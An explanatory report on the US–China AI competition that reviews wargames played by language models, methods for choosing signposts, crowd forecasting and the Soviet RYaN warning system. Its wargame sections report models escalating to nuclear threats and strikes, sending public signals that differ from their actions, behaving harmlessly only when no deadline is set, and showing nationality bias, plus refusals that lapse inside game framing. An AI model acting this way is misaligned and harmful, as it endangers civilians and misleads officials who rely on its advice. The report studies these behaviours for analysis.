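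Players' trust in machines differed between the games. Players at the Institute for Security and Technology discounted AI advice, while some teams in the cyber game gave a machine control over nuclear retaliation. This is probably because the institute's players could still rely on people, whereas the vulnerable teams in the cyber game feared that no human order would get through. Leaders who dislike AI in peacetime exercises therefore might not keep it away from nuclear weapons in a crisis.

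## Wargames played by language models

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also play wargames. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) estimate that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players take months to play dozens. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

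### How a game runs

A researcher writes a prompt that specifies which country the model leads, how strong each side is and what the dispute is about. The prompt may also give the leader a personality or a goal. Each turn, the model picks a move, usually from a menu. A referee, which can be a set of rules, a person or another model, decides the outcome, which goes into the next prompt. The researcher scores each possible move before the game for how far it escalates the crisis, so games can be compared by their highest scores.

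*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes a detailed version built at King's College London. Players choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender, which scores −95, to strategic nuclear war, which scores 1,000. Nuclear threats start at 125, and the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons starts at 450. Players see descriptions of the options but not the scores. Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's move, and then simultaneously choose a public signal and an action, which need not match the signal. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaces an action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced is told.

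Researchers have to repeat these games because models answer partly at random. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, put thousands of multiple-choice questions to eight models five times each. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder option in others.

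### Adviser or stand-in

People run wargames with language models for two purposes, which are easy to confuse. One is to learn how AI would behave if it advised commanders, so it doesn't matter whether a person would have made the same move. The other is to anticipate how human crises might unfold, with models standing in for officials who are too busy or too expensive to play. For this second purpose, a model that plays well but unlike a person is misleading. If models use nuclear weapons in most games, this is a warning about AI advisers, but not evidence that Xi Jinping or an American president would do the same.

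In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models produce data about models and very little about people. League and Dawson largely agree, but they think model behavior is worth studying in its own right because they expect future decision-makers to be teams of people and AI.

Games are an imperfect guide to how AI advisers would behave, too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model that makes a recommendation in a wargame might therefore refuse an officer who asks directly. A real military system would also have its own instructions and documents, and someone would have to decide whether to follow its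 advice. The best test would have officers use that system.

### Experts and models in the same US–China crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the wargame that most closely matches the US–China competition. It gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Players advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Players then had to plan for China's response. Each model wrote out a discussion among all six members of a team before choosing the team's actions.

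The experts and the models both changed their plans according to whether China was escalating or trying to preserve the status quo. The experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not respond to the weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a standard test would miss a real difference between rates of 50 and 70 percent nearly four times in ten.

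The models differed clearly from the experts on particular actions. All three were more likely than the experts to tell the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

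In the simulated discussions, the invented advisers made short statements and almost never disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. This is a serious problem for foresight, because an analyst might want to know how a crisis would change under a more cautious Chinese leader, and these models would have shown no significant change.

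The models are now old, but results for newer ones are not much more encouraging. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with American students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

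The comparison may be unfair to the models. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while under the published prompt a model chooses for both rounds in a single answer. The students were also not officials. But the models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, and every model chose more severe actions in the second round, so the explanations were a poor guide to the choices.

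### Frontier models in nuclear crises

Much of the worry about AI players goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, played the leaders of invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and arms races developed. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

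In Payne's study, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as rival nuclear powers. At least one side passed the score for tactical nuclear use in 20 of them. The exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Reached the score for tactical nuclear use | Reached the score for a strategic nuclear threat |
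| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

GPT-5.2's play changed the most when games had a deadline. It held back and lost in games without one, but its typical peak score rose from 175 to 900 when the game had a stated final turn. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, and GPT-5.2 then won by threatening a strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 would have appeared harmless in a safety test without a deadline. However, the deadline may not be the only cause of the change, because the games with deadlines also had different plots, including fear of a first strike and a regime fighting for survival.

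The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but they chose none of them in more than 600 moves. Nuclear threats and strikes were weak deterrents, since the opponent backed down after only 25 percent of them.

The 95 percent figure needs careful reading because it appears to count every move that scores 450 or more, including a strategic threat, which scores 850 even if nobody fires a weapon. One Claude player chose this threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Accidents also raised some scores. Full strategic war broke out three times: Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. The 21 games were spread over seven plots, so few repeated the same conditions.

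Nuclear use also looks more common when counted by game than by decision. In the multiple-choice questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose a nuclear strike in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, at least one would do so in 48 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98³²). The different ways of counting therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies. The rest presumably comes from playing against an opponent who escalates too.

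### Games with less escalation

League and Dawson ran a wargame in which AI players handled a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson, who had expected them to escalate. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

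League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets and not from the models' disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have shown this. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no assigned goals at first, and they had no menu of actions. League and Dawson therefore cannot tell which difference prevented escalation.

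Leo Keay reports more limited escalation in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Keay ran hundreds of simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war, well before its survival as a state was in question. The strikes were usually limited, and stalemates or bargaining were more common than clear victories.

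If this is true of real leaders, an American success in defending Taiwan could be the most dangerous moment of the war. Keay says that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to the same conclusion. But he had given the model insights from wargames, along with doctrine and historical cases, so the matching result is not independent confirmation. The article doesn't name the model or report how often each outcome occurred.

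*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a third case, in which the AI played against people. George Mason University's National Security Institute held the game in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and other senior officers in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. It kept up pressure for five turns with armed coast guard ships, a ban on oil exports and staged media footage, but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found its play coherent but too logical, with none of the sudden, personal risk-taking they associate with Vladimir Putin.

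Much of this restraint came from the prompt, which penalized escalation because it risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The designers also described Russia as a set of institutions and did not tell the model how Putin makes decisions. A simulated Beijing built the same way would probably also be too orderly.

### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie blame the models' training texts. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and little of it covers how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts private, so models learn from the public statements.

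Some evidence suggests that training affects the models' choices. On identical questions about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. When Touchent changed only the language of the game, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. But training can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson got both peace and nuclear war from the same kind of players by changing the game.

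Changes to the prompt affect the models' answers, some more than others. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and did not change significantly for the others. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect. The average share of nuclear answers was 10 percent for the United States and 31 percent for North Korea. In Payne's games, the prompt for one scenario warned that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated this line as a reason to press its advantage.

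Limited menus are a weaker explanation of escalation. Payne's models had eight options for conceding and chose none of them. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives that models then proposed resembled the option they usually chose. A limited menu might still matter in a long game, where a player who writes its own moves can combine a threat with an offer.

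Neither models nor human players lose anything in a simulated nuclear war, yet only 9 percent of the human teams in the large cyber game that Schneider and colleagues ran used nuclear weapons. What the rules reward may matter more than the absence of real consequences. In Touchent's game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches them. The George Mason game penalized escalation, and no nuclear escalation occurred.

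The referee is a less obvious possible cause of escalation. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a model acting as referee can escalate a crisis by how it interprets ambiguous moves. If it describes a naval patrol as a blockade, even cautious players will respond as they would to a blockade.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these causes. It would use one version of one model in one scenario and vary two things: whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether the game gives them a goal or they set their own. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. The same design could test the other explanations with a few additions:

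| Suspected cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals in the prompt | assigned or self-chosen goals | more nuclear use with assigned goals, with or without a menu |
| Limited menus | menu or freely written moves | less nuclear use with free moves |
| No cost to the player | whether nuclear war counts as a loss for both sides | less nuclear use when both lose |
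| Training texts | extra training on how wars end | high nuclear use in every version, until the extra training |
| The referee | model or fixed rules | less nuclear use with fixed rules |

The first three rows make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the game. With 50 runs of each version, every comparison would be between two sets of 200 games, enough to detect a difference of 14 percentage points about 80% of the time. The causes may also work together. For example, if training has taught models to pursue any assigned goal very hard, nuclear use would be high only in games that assign one.

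### What thousands of cheap runs can add

Running a wargame more times gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, but doesn't make the model a better guide to how real leaders would behave. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 60 percent of 1,000 games, its true rate is almost certainly between 57 and 63 percent. The rate for real leaders in the same crisis could still be 5 percent, and another million games would not reveal the difference. League and Dawson make the same point about bias, which every copy of a model shares.

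Changing the details of a wargame can expose some biases that rerunning the same game cannot. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two versions of a confrontation, with only the country names swapped. Sonnet struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. In a related test, its willingness to strike depended on the nationality of the enemy civilians who would die, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A Taiwan game with Sonnet playing both sides might therefore show a restrained Beijing and an aggressive Washington, no matter how many times it was run.

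Models' answers can differ between countries for reasons other than bias. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such answers may reflect real policy, or may repeat what a government says about itself. Models can also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on hundreds of articles about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 might similarly have China invade that year, regardless of events in the game.

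Cheap wargame runs with language models, like exploratory games with people, are most useful for finding unexpected moves. In a game at George Mason, ChatGPT invented a legal justification for the Russian platform, and the NATO officers argued over how to answer this baseless but plausible claim. Matlin is stricter and wants wargames involving language models to inform policy only if their organizers can show, with evidence others can check, that the games are safe to rely on.

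AI players could also help researchers make better use of human players. A team studying Taiwan could run all eight versions of a game with several models, drop the changes that made no difference to any model, and give the two most interesting versions to real officials. This would risk discarding a change that matters only to people, so the team should also try a few of the rejected versions on human players.

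## How signposts are chosen and tested

Scenarios and wargames can produce dozens of plausible futures for the US–China competition. Signposts can help a planner notice early which one is developing, but only if analysts decide in advance what to look for and what it would mean.

### Starting from what a plan assumes

The US Army used to plan by extending trends, an approach that became much less reliable when the Soviet Union collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed that planners instead take an existing plan and ask what it takes for granted. Their method, which they developed at RAND, has five steps:

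1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Find the ones that a plausible event could break before the plan's end date.
3. Name signposts that would show each of these assumptions becoming more or less secure.
4. Take "shaping" actions to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Take "hedging" actions to prepare for its failure.

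For an Army study of the next 30 years, researchers asked 16 experts at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. One question was whether the United Nations had become united and strong enough to enforce sanctions. A yes would weaken the assumption that the US Army would play a primary role in keeping the world stable.

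A signpost for that change would be the UN stepping into a conflict instead of the United States. Nobody would have much reason to fake this, but it is hard to interpret. Dewar and colleagues thought that even three such cases in the next four conflicts would not be conclusive. Signposts for new weapons were clearer, because armies usually demonstrate a weapon well before they field it. But the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise. Planners should hedge immediately against a change whose first clear sign may be a war.

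Suppose an American plan to defend Taiwan assumes that the PLA's AI will stay at least two years behind. Stolen weights, smuggled chips or better Chinese training methods could each make this assumption false, and each would produce evidence in a different place. The Pentagon would therefore need several signposts and would depend on others, such as AI companies and customs officials, to watch some of them. Improving laboratory security would be a shaping action, and running an exercise in which the Chinese side has equally good AI would be a hedging action.

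These signposts can show that a plan is failing, but they may not show which trajectory is replacing the one the plan assumed. For example, if the PLA caught up, a two-sided race or an adoption contest could follow.

### How much an observation should change the odds

A good signpost should be observable early enough to act on, hard for a rival to fake, and much more likely under one trajectory than under the others. The last requirement is easy to overlook, because a dramatic event can be about equally likely in every future.

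Bayes's rule makes the requirement exact. For each trajectory, an analyst multiplies its probability before the observation by the chance of the observation if that trajectory is the true one. The analyst then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new probabilities.

The numbers below are illustrative, and the example assumes that exactly one of three trajectories will occur, although real ones can overlap. The two observations are a working channel through which the two governments discuss AI incidents and a speech in which a leader calls AI vital.

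| | Two-sided race | Managed rivalry | Adoption contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of seeing a working channel | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Probability after the channel** | **0.29** | **0.53** | **0.18** |
| Chance of hearing the speech | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **Probability after only the speech** | **0.52** | **0.29** | **0.18** |

For the channel, the products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.06, which sum to 0.34. The probability of managed rivalry therefore rises to 0.18 / 0.34, or 0.53, making it the most likely trajectory. The speech barely changes the probabilities, because leaders would probably give it under any of the trajectories.

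A signpost's absence is also evidence, provided the analyst has set a deadline for it. If no channel exists by the deadline, the probability of a race rises to 0.61 and that of managed rivalry falls to 0.18.

Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the governments open a channel and then hold a drill to test it. Treating the drill as a separate observation with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of managed rivalry from 0.53 to 0.74. But if any two governments with a working channel would hold a drill, the drill adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.53.

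Bayes's rule requires analysts to state what they expect, though the answer is still subjective because the likelihoods are judgments. Analysts should set the likelihoods before the event, because afterward they can choose numbers that leave their opinion unchanged.

### Turning scenarios into forecast questions

A signpost is easier to watch if it has a date and a definite answer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to build such questions in 2020 with a forecasting site called Foretell. As Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explain, they began with a matrix for the year 2025. Its axes were US–China tensions and the fortunes of the American AI industry. They dropped the box in which tensions eased and the industry declined, because experts thought it unlikely, and kept three scenarios:

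- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the industry declines.

The team broke each scenario into predictors, and each predictor into measures that someone already tracks, because a predictor such as "tensions" is too vague to forecast directly. The measures for tensions were trade, visas for exceptionally talented Chinese people, public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, saw each measure's past values and predicted the next ones.

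The team then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's confidence interval, so that a given difference counted for more in a normally steady series. For example, US–China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, which gives a score of 1.5. The crowd expected a bigger shortfall for 2021, $142 billion, but the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the score was 0.9.

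The four measures of tension averaged 0.6, while military and commercial investment in AI research each scored 0.2. The preliminary results therefore put the two scenarios with rising tensions close together, with a slight lean toward Tense Economic-Security Balance. That scenario also best matched 2025, but a random guess among the three scenarios had a one-in-three chance of being right.

These scores measure how surprising a result is, which is different from how strongly it supports a scenario. Remote jobs for software engineers scored 5.2, far higher than any other measure, probably because of the COVID-19 pandemic. That result favored the Virtually Integrated scenario, but the results on tensions and military spending counted against it. Page and colleagues sensibly decided not to combine the results into one score per scenario until they had more measures.

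The method also measured little of how armed forces use AI. It counted the Pentagon's research contracts and grants but did not track whether soldiers used the results, and it had no measure of the PLA's AI. The fuller list by Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, includes territorial conflicts. One clearly military question about these was whether violent conflict would occur in the South China Sea in the first half of 2021. Page and Barker (2020), in *Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea*, report that the crowd put the chance at 17 percent, or about one in a thousand per day.

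In March 2021 CSET reported that, in early results, the crowd's forecasts had been more accurate than projections from historical data. The University of Maryland ran a successor called INFER from 2022, which became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting program on policy, but it has since closed. Its archive contains 298 scored questions and forecaster rankings. Researchers can use the archive to check accuracy on single questions, but the broader idea that a cluster of answers can show which scenario is arriving remains mostly untested.

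### RAND's triggers for revising a plan

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, gives two examples of triggers for revising plans that assume AGI is far away. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the other is that AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, while human researchers directed and checked the work.

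The review also lists five kinds of indicator, each connected to a question that divides forecasters:

| What to watch | What it could help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Scores on reasoning tests that reward generalization over memorization | whether current methods are enough for AGI |
| The share of AI research that AI systems do | whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
| Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | how long it takes for a new capability to change the economy |
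| The cost of training, and whether more computing power still helps | whether scaling is reaching its limits |
| Performance on cyber, biological and autonomous tasks | whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

Only the last row is directly about security, and no row measures how armies use AI. If both of RAND's triggers occurred, a planner would know that AI was advancing quickly, but not whether China could copy the advance or which military would use it first. For the US–China competition, planners also need measures of military adoption and of the gap between the two countries.

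Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI changes the world in the late 2020s. They want analysts to follow several indicators in real time, as financial traders do, and to look for sudden jumps as well as trends. Tests also become outdated quickly. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best models' scores rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, close to the experts' 90 percent. After that, leading models scored too similarly for the test to be much use in comparing them. The review's table seems to have been out of date before it was published. It puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but another chapter reports a score of roughly 85 percent in February 2026.

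They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and crossed many other remarkable thresholds, but no single one has caused a dramatic change in policy, and people disagree about what each one means. This is a fair objection to automatic sanctions or military action, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. A reasonable compromise would commit them to meet within two weeks of a trigger and record why they did or didn't change the plan.

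The companies that build frontier AI can best measure how much of their research is automated, but they may not want rivals or regulators to know. Outsiders will have to guess unless the companies agree on common measures, as Sarma and colleagues suggest they do, perhaps with the government's help.

### Operation RYaN

The Soviet warning system VRYAN is the best-known case in which a list of signposts may have strengthened a false fear. It was part of a larger program, usually called Operation RYaN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A KGB institute began work on new warning methods in 1979. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the operation in May 1981 and claimed that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses 233 pages of translated East German intelligence documents to describe how the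 operation worked. By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalog of 292 indicators and had created 300 positions for the operation.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists many official cars in the White House parking lot, canceled speeches, officials suddenly leaving dinners, and government offices working on Sundays. It also lists press statements that Soviet policy is becoming more aggressive. Nearly all of these could happen in an ordinary political crisis, or because Americans feared a Soviet attack.

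Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance Washington is preparing an attack is 1 in 1,000, and that a full parking lot is three times as likely if it is preparing one as if it isn't. Seeing a full parking lot raises the chance to only about 3 in 1,000. An analyst who saw ten signs of this strength and treated them as independent would put the chance at 98 percent. But the signs may not be independent, because one budget crisis could fill the parking lot, cancel the speeches and keep officials at work on Sunday.

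There is no evidence that the KGB made this calculation. Its documents don't appear to rank the indicators or set a numerical threshold for concluding that an attack was coming, so each reader had to decide how alarmed to be. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would have prepared for war themselves.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a vicious circle in which Moscow demanded alarming reports, became alarmed by them and demanded more. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, adds that the VRYAN computer model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a preemptive attack might be justified. A false alarm from the model could have led Moscow to start a war.

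Historians disagree about how close this came to happening in November 1983, when NATO practiced releasing nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, dates its first operations to 1984 and doubts that it ever worked fully. But the National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's account of the KGB's efforts from 1981 and show that worries about war reached the Politburo. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, judged that the Soviet fears were probably genuine.

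These findings are compatible, because KGB officers could send alarming reports for years before the full system was ready. The evidence that RYaN added to Moscow's fear is fairly good, although the account of the vicious circle comes mainly from Gordievsky. The evidence that it nearly caused a war in 1983 is much weaker.

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, worried about being deceived by the agency's indicators of an attack. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, wrote that analysts had to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis. Yet the monthly reports continued until April 1989, as the Cold War was ending. To test whether its fear was justified, the KGB also needed a list of signs that no attack was coming, and officers who could report them without being penalized.

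American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board thought this was far too confident. It recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation and estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it. For example, an analyst might see only a 20 percent chance that Beijing truly fears an attack on its AI data centers. But if the fear is real and Washington ignores it, a routine exercise could start a war, so Washington should plan the exercise with that fear in mind.

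### Signposts that are secret, fake or public

The KGB and its East German partners counted cars and officials working late partly because they had no agent who could report an American decision to attack. Analysts of the PLA may be similarly tempted to count patents, research papers and drones in parades. Such counts should carry weight only if there is good reason to think they change with something more important that analysts cannot see, such as how often Chinese commanders follow an AI system's advice.

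A rival can also fake a signpost. Suppose a government intent on racing would open an incident channel half the time, just to look responsible. In the earlier example, the chance of seeing a channel in a race would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A new channel would then raise the probability of managed rivalry only from 0.30 to 0.37, and a race would remain the most likely trajectory at 0.51. Both sides using the channel during a real incident is therefore better evidence of managed rivalry than their agreeing to open it.

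Companies and forecasters can mislead analysts too. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, and that OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and had access to most of its problems. Page and colleagues recognized that forecasters might give dishonest answers to promote a policy. This would be a particular danger if a forecast could trigger sanctions or a larger military budget.

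Publishing a signpost can make it less useful. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If Washington promised to relax chip controls when Beijing opened an incident channel, Beijing might open one and never answer it. If the PLA learned that analysts watched its exercises to see whether officers act on software's advice without waiting for a general, it could hide those exercises.

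But publishing signposts can also help. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips improve and became a target that the industry planned around. A published signpost for managed rivalry, such as a joint drill on AI accidents, could give both governments something to work toward. It makes sense to publish a signpost if a rival would do good by meeting it, and to keep it secret if the rival would try to hide the evidence. Officials should still write down the secret ones, with dates, so that they can't quietly change the test later.

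### Who does this work in government

Several American agencies do parts of this work. Intelligence analysts already use scenarios and "red teams", which argue from a rival's point of view. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that they should keep these methods and add explicit probabilities and well-defined questions.

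The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both evaluate AI models. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the US center's budget at $10 million, less than a top laboratory may pay one senior researcher. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. These reviews could give officials an early look at American models, but not at Chinese ones.

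In 2025 the US government moved to close two offices that looked further ahead. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had compared American and foreign military power since the 1970s, but he also asked for a plan to rebuild it. In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would close the group that produced *Global Trends*, a public report on the coming decades published about every four years.

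### Ten signposts for the five trajectories

The idea for each signpost comes from the works in the table, but matching a signpost to a trajectory is a matter of judgment. The last column gives a reason to check further before changing a plan.

| Signpost | Source of the idea | Trajectory it favors | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does over half of AI research in one country while the other falls further behind | Sarma and colleagues | One-sided lead | Companies may hide or exaggerate their progress |
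| American and Chinese systems both complete multiweek software projects alone | Sarma and colleagues | Two-sided race | One side may simply have copied the other |
| Military AI spending in both countries rises far above its past trend | Page and colleagues | Two-sided race | Budgets may be secret, or old programs may have new labels |
| Chinese developers repeatedly match new American models within months | Sullivan and Feldman | Adoption contest | Public tests leave out secret models |
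| Both militaries can get similar models, but one puts them into routine use a year sooner | Scharre | Adoption contest | An announcement is not the same as routine use |
| Both governments use an incident channel during a real AI accident | Xiao | Managed rivalry | One side may be playing for time |
| Each government lets the other verify a limit on its AI | Abraham and colleagues | Managed rivalry | Forbidden work may continue at secret sites |
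| A deadly clash in the South China Sea spreads to other areas | Page and Barker | Breakdown | AI may have played no part in it |
| One government attacks the other's AI data centers | Delaney | Breakdown | An accident can look like sabotage |
| Criminals or armed groups obtain the weights of a frontier model | Pavel and colleagues | Breakdown | They may lack the chips to run it |

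## What the signposts showed by December 2026

Between September and early December 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese use of American chips, and the Pentagon set dates for a new drone warfare command. The agreement favors the managed rivalry scenario, the chip limits could lead to a one-sided lead or a fiercer race, and the command would make sense in almost any future. An adoption contest would be visible in how the two militaries use AI from day to day, but there is little public evidence about that use.

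### The gap between the best models

In August 2026 American experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind the United States in developing the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews. Opponents of a slowdown in AI development, including some in the Trump administration, also believed the American lead was about six months. Outsiders can compare only the models they know about, so the real gap is wider if American companies keep their strongest models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

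Models also improve more in six months than they used to. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On 20 November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

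At that pace there are 1.7 doublings in six months, so horizons more than triple. When the leading country's models reach 27 hours, those of a country six months behind would reach about 8.5 hours. In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which made a six-month gap a factor of only 1.8. The gap in what the two countries' models can do could therefore widen even if China stays six months behind.

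The calculation may be wrong to assume that Chinese models follow the same curve with a delay. Most of METR's tasks are also software problems with checkable answers. They are much more like breaking into a computer network than planning a landing on Taiwan, where nobody knows the right answer until the battle. The figures are therefore most relevant to cyber operations.

They also give a rough date for one signpost of a two-sided race, which is that American and Chinese systems can both complete multiweek software projects alone. If the trend continues, public American models will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, and Chinese models six months behind would get there around November 2027. The signpost would come later, because a model that succeeds at such projects half the time still needs someone to check its work.

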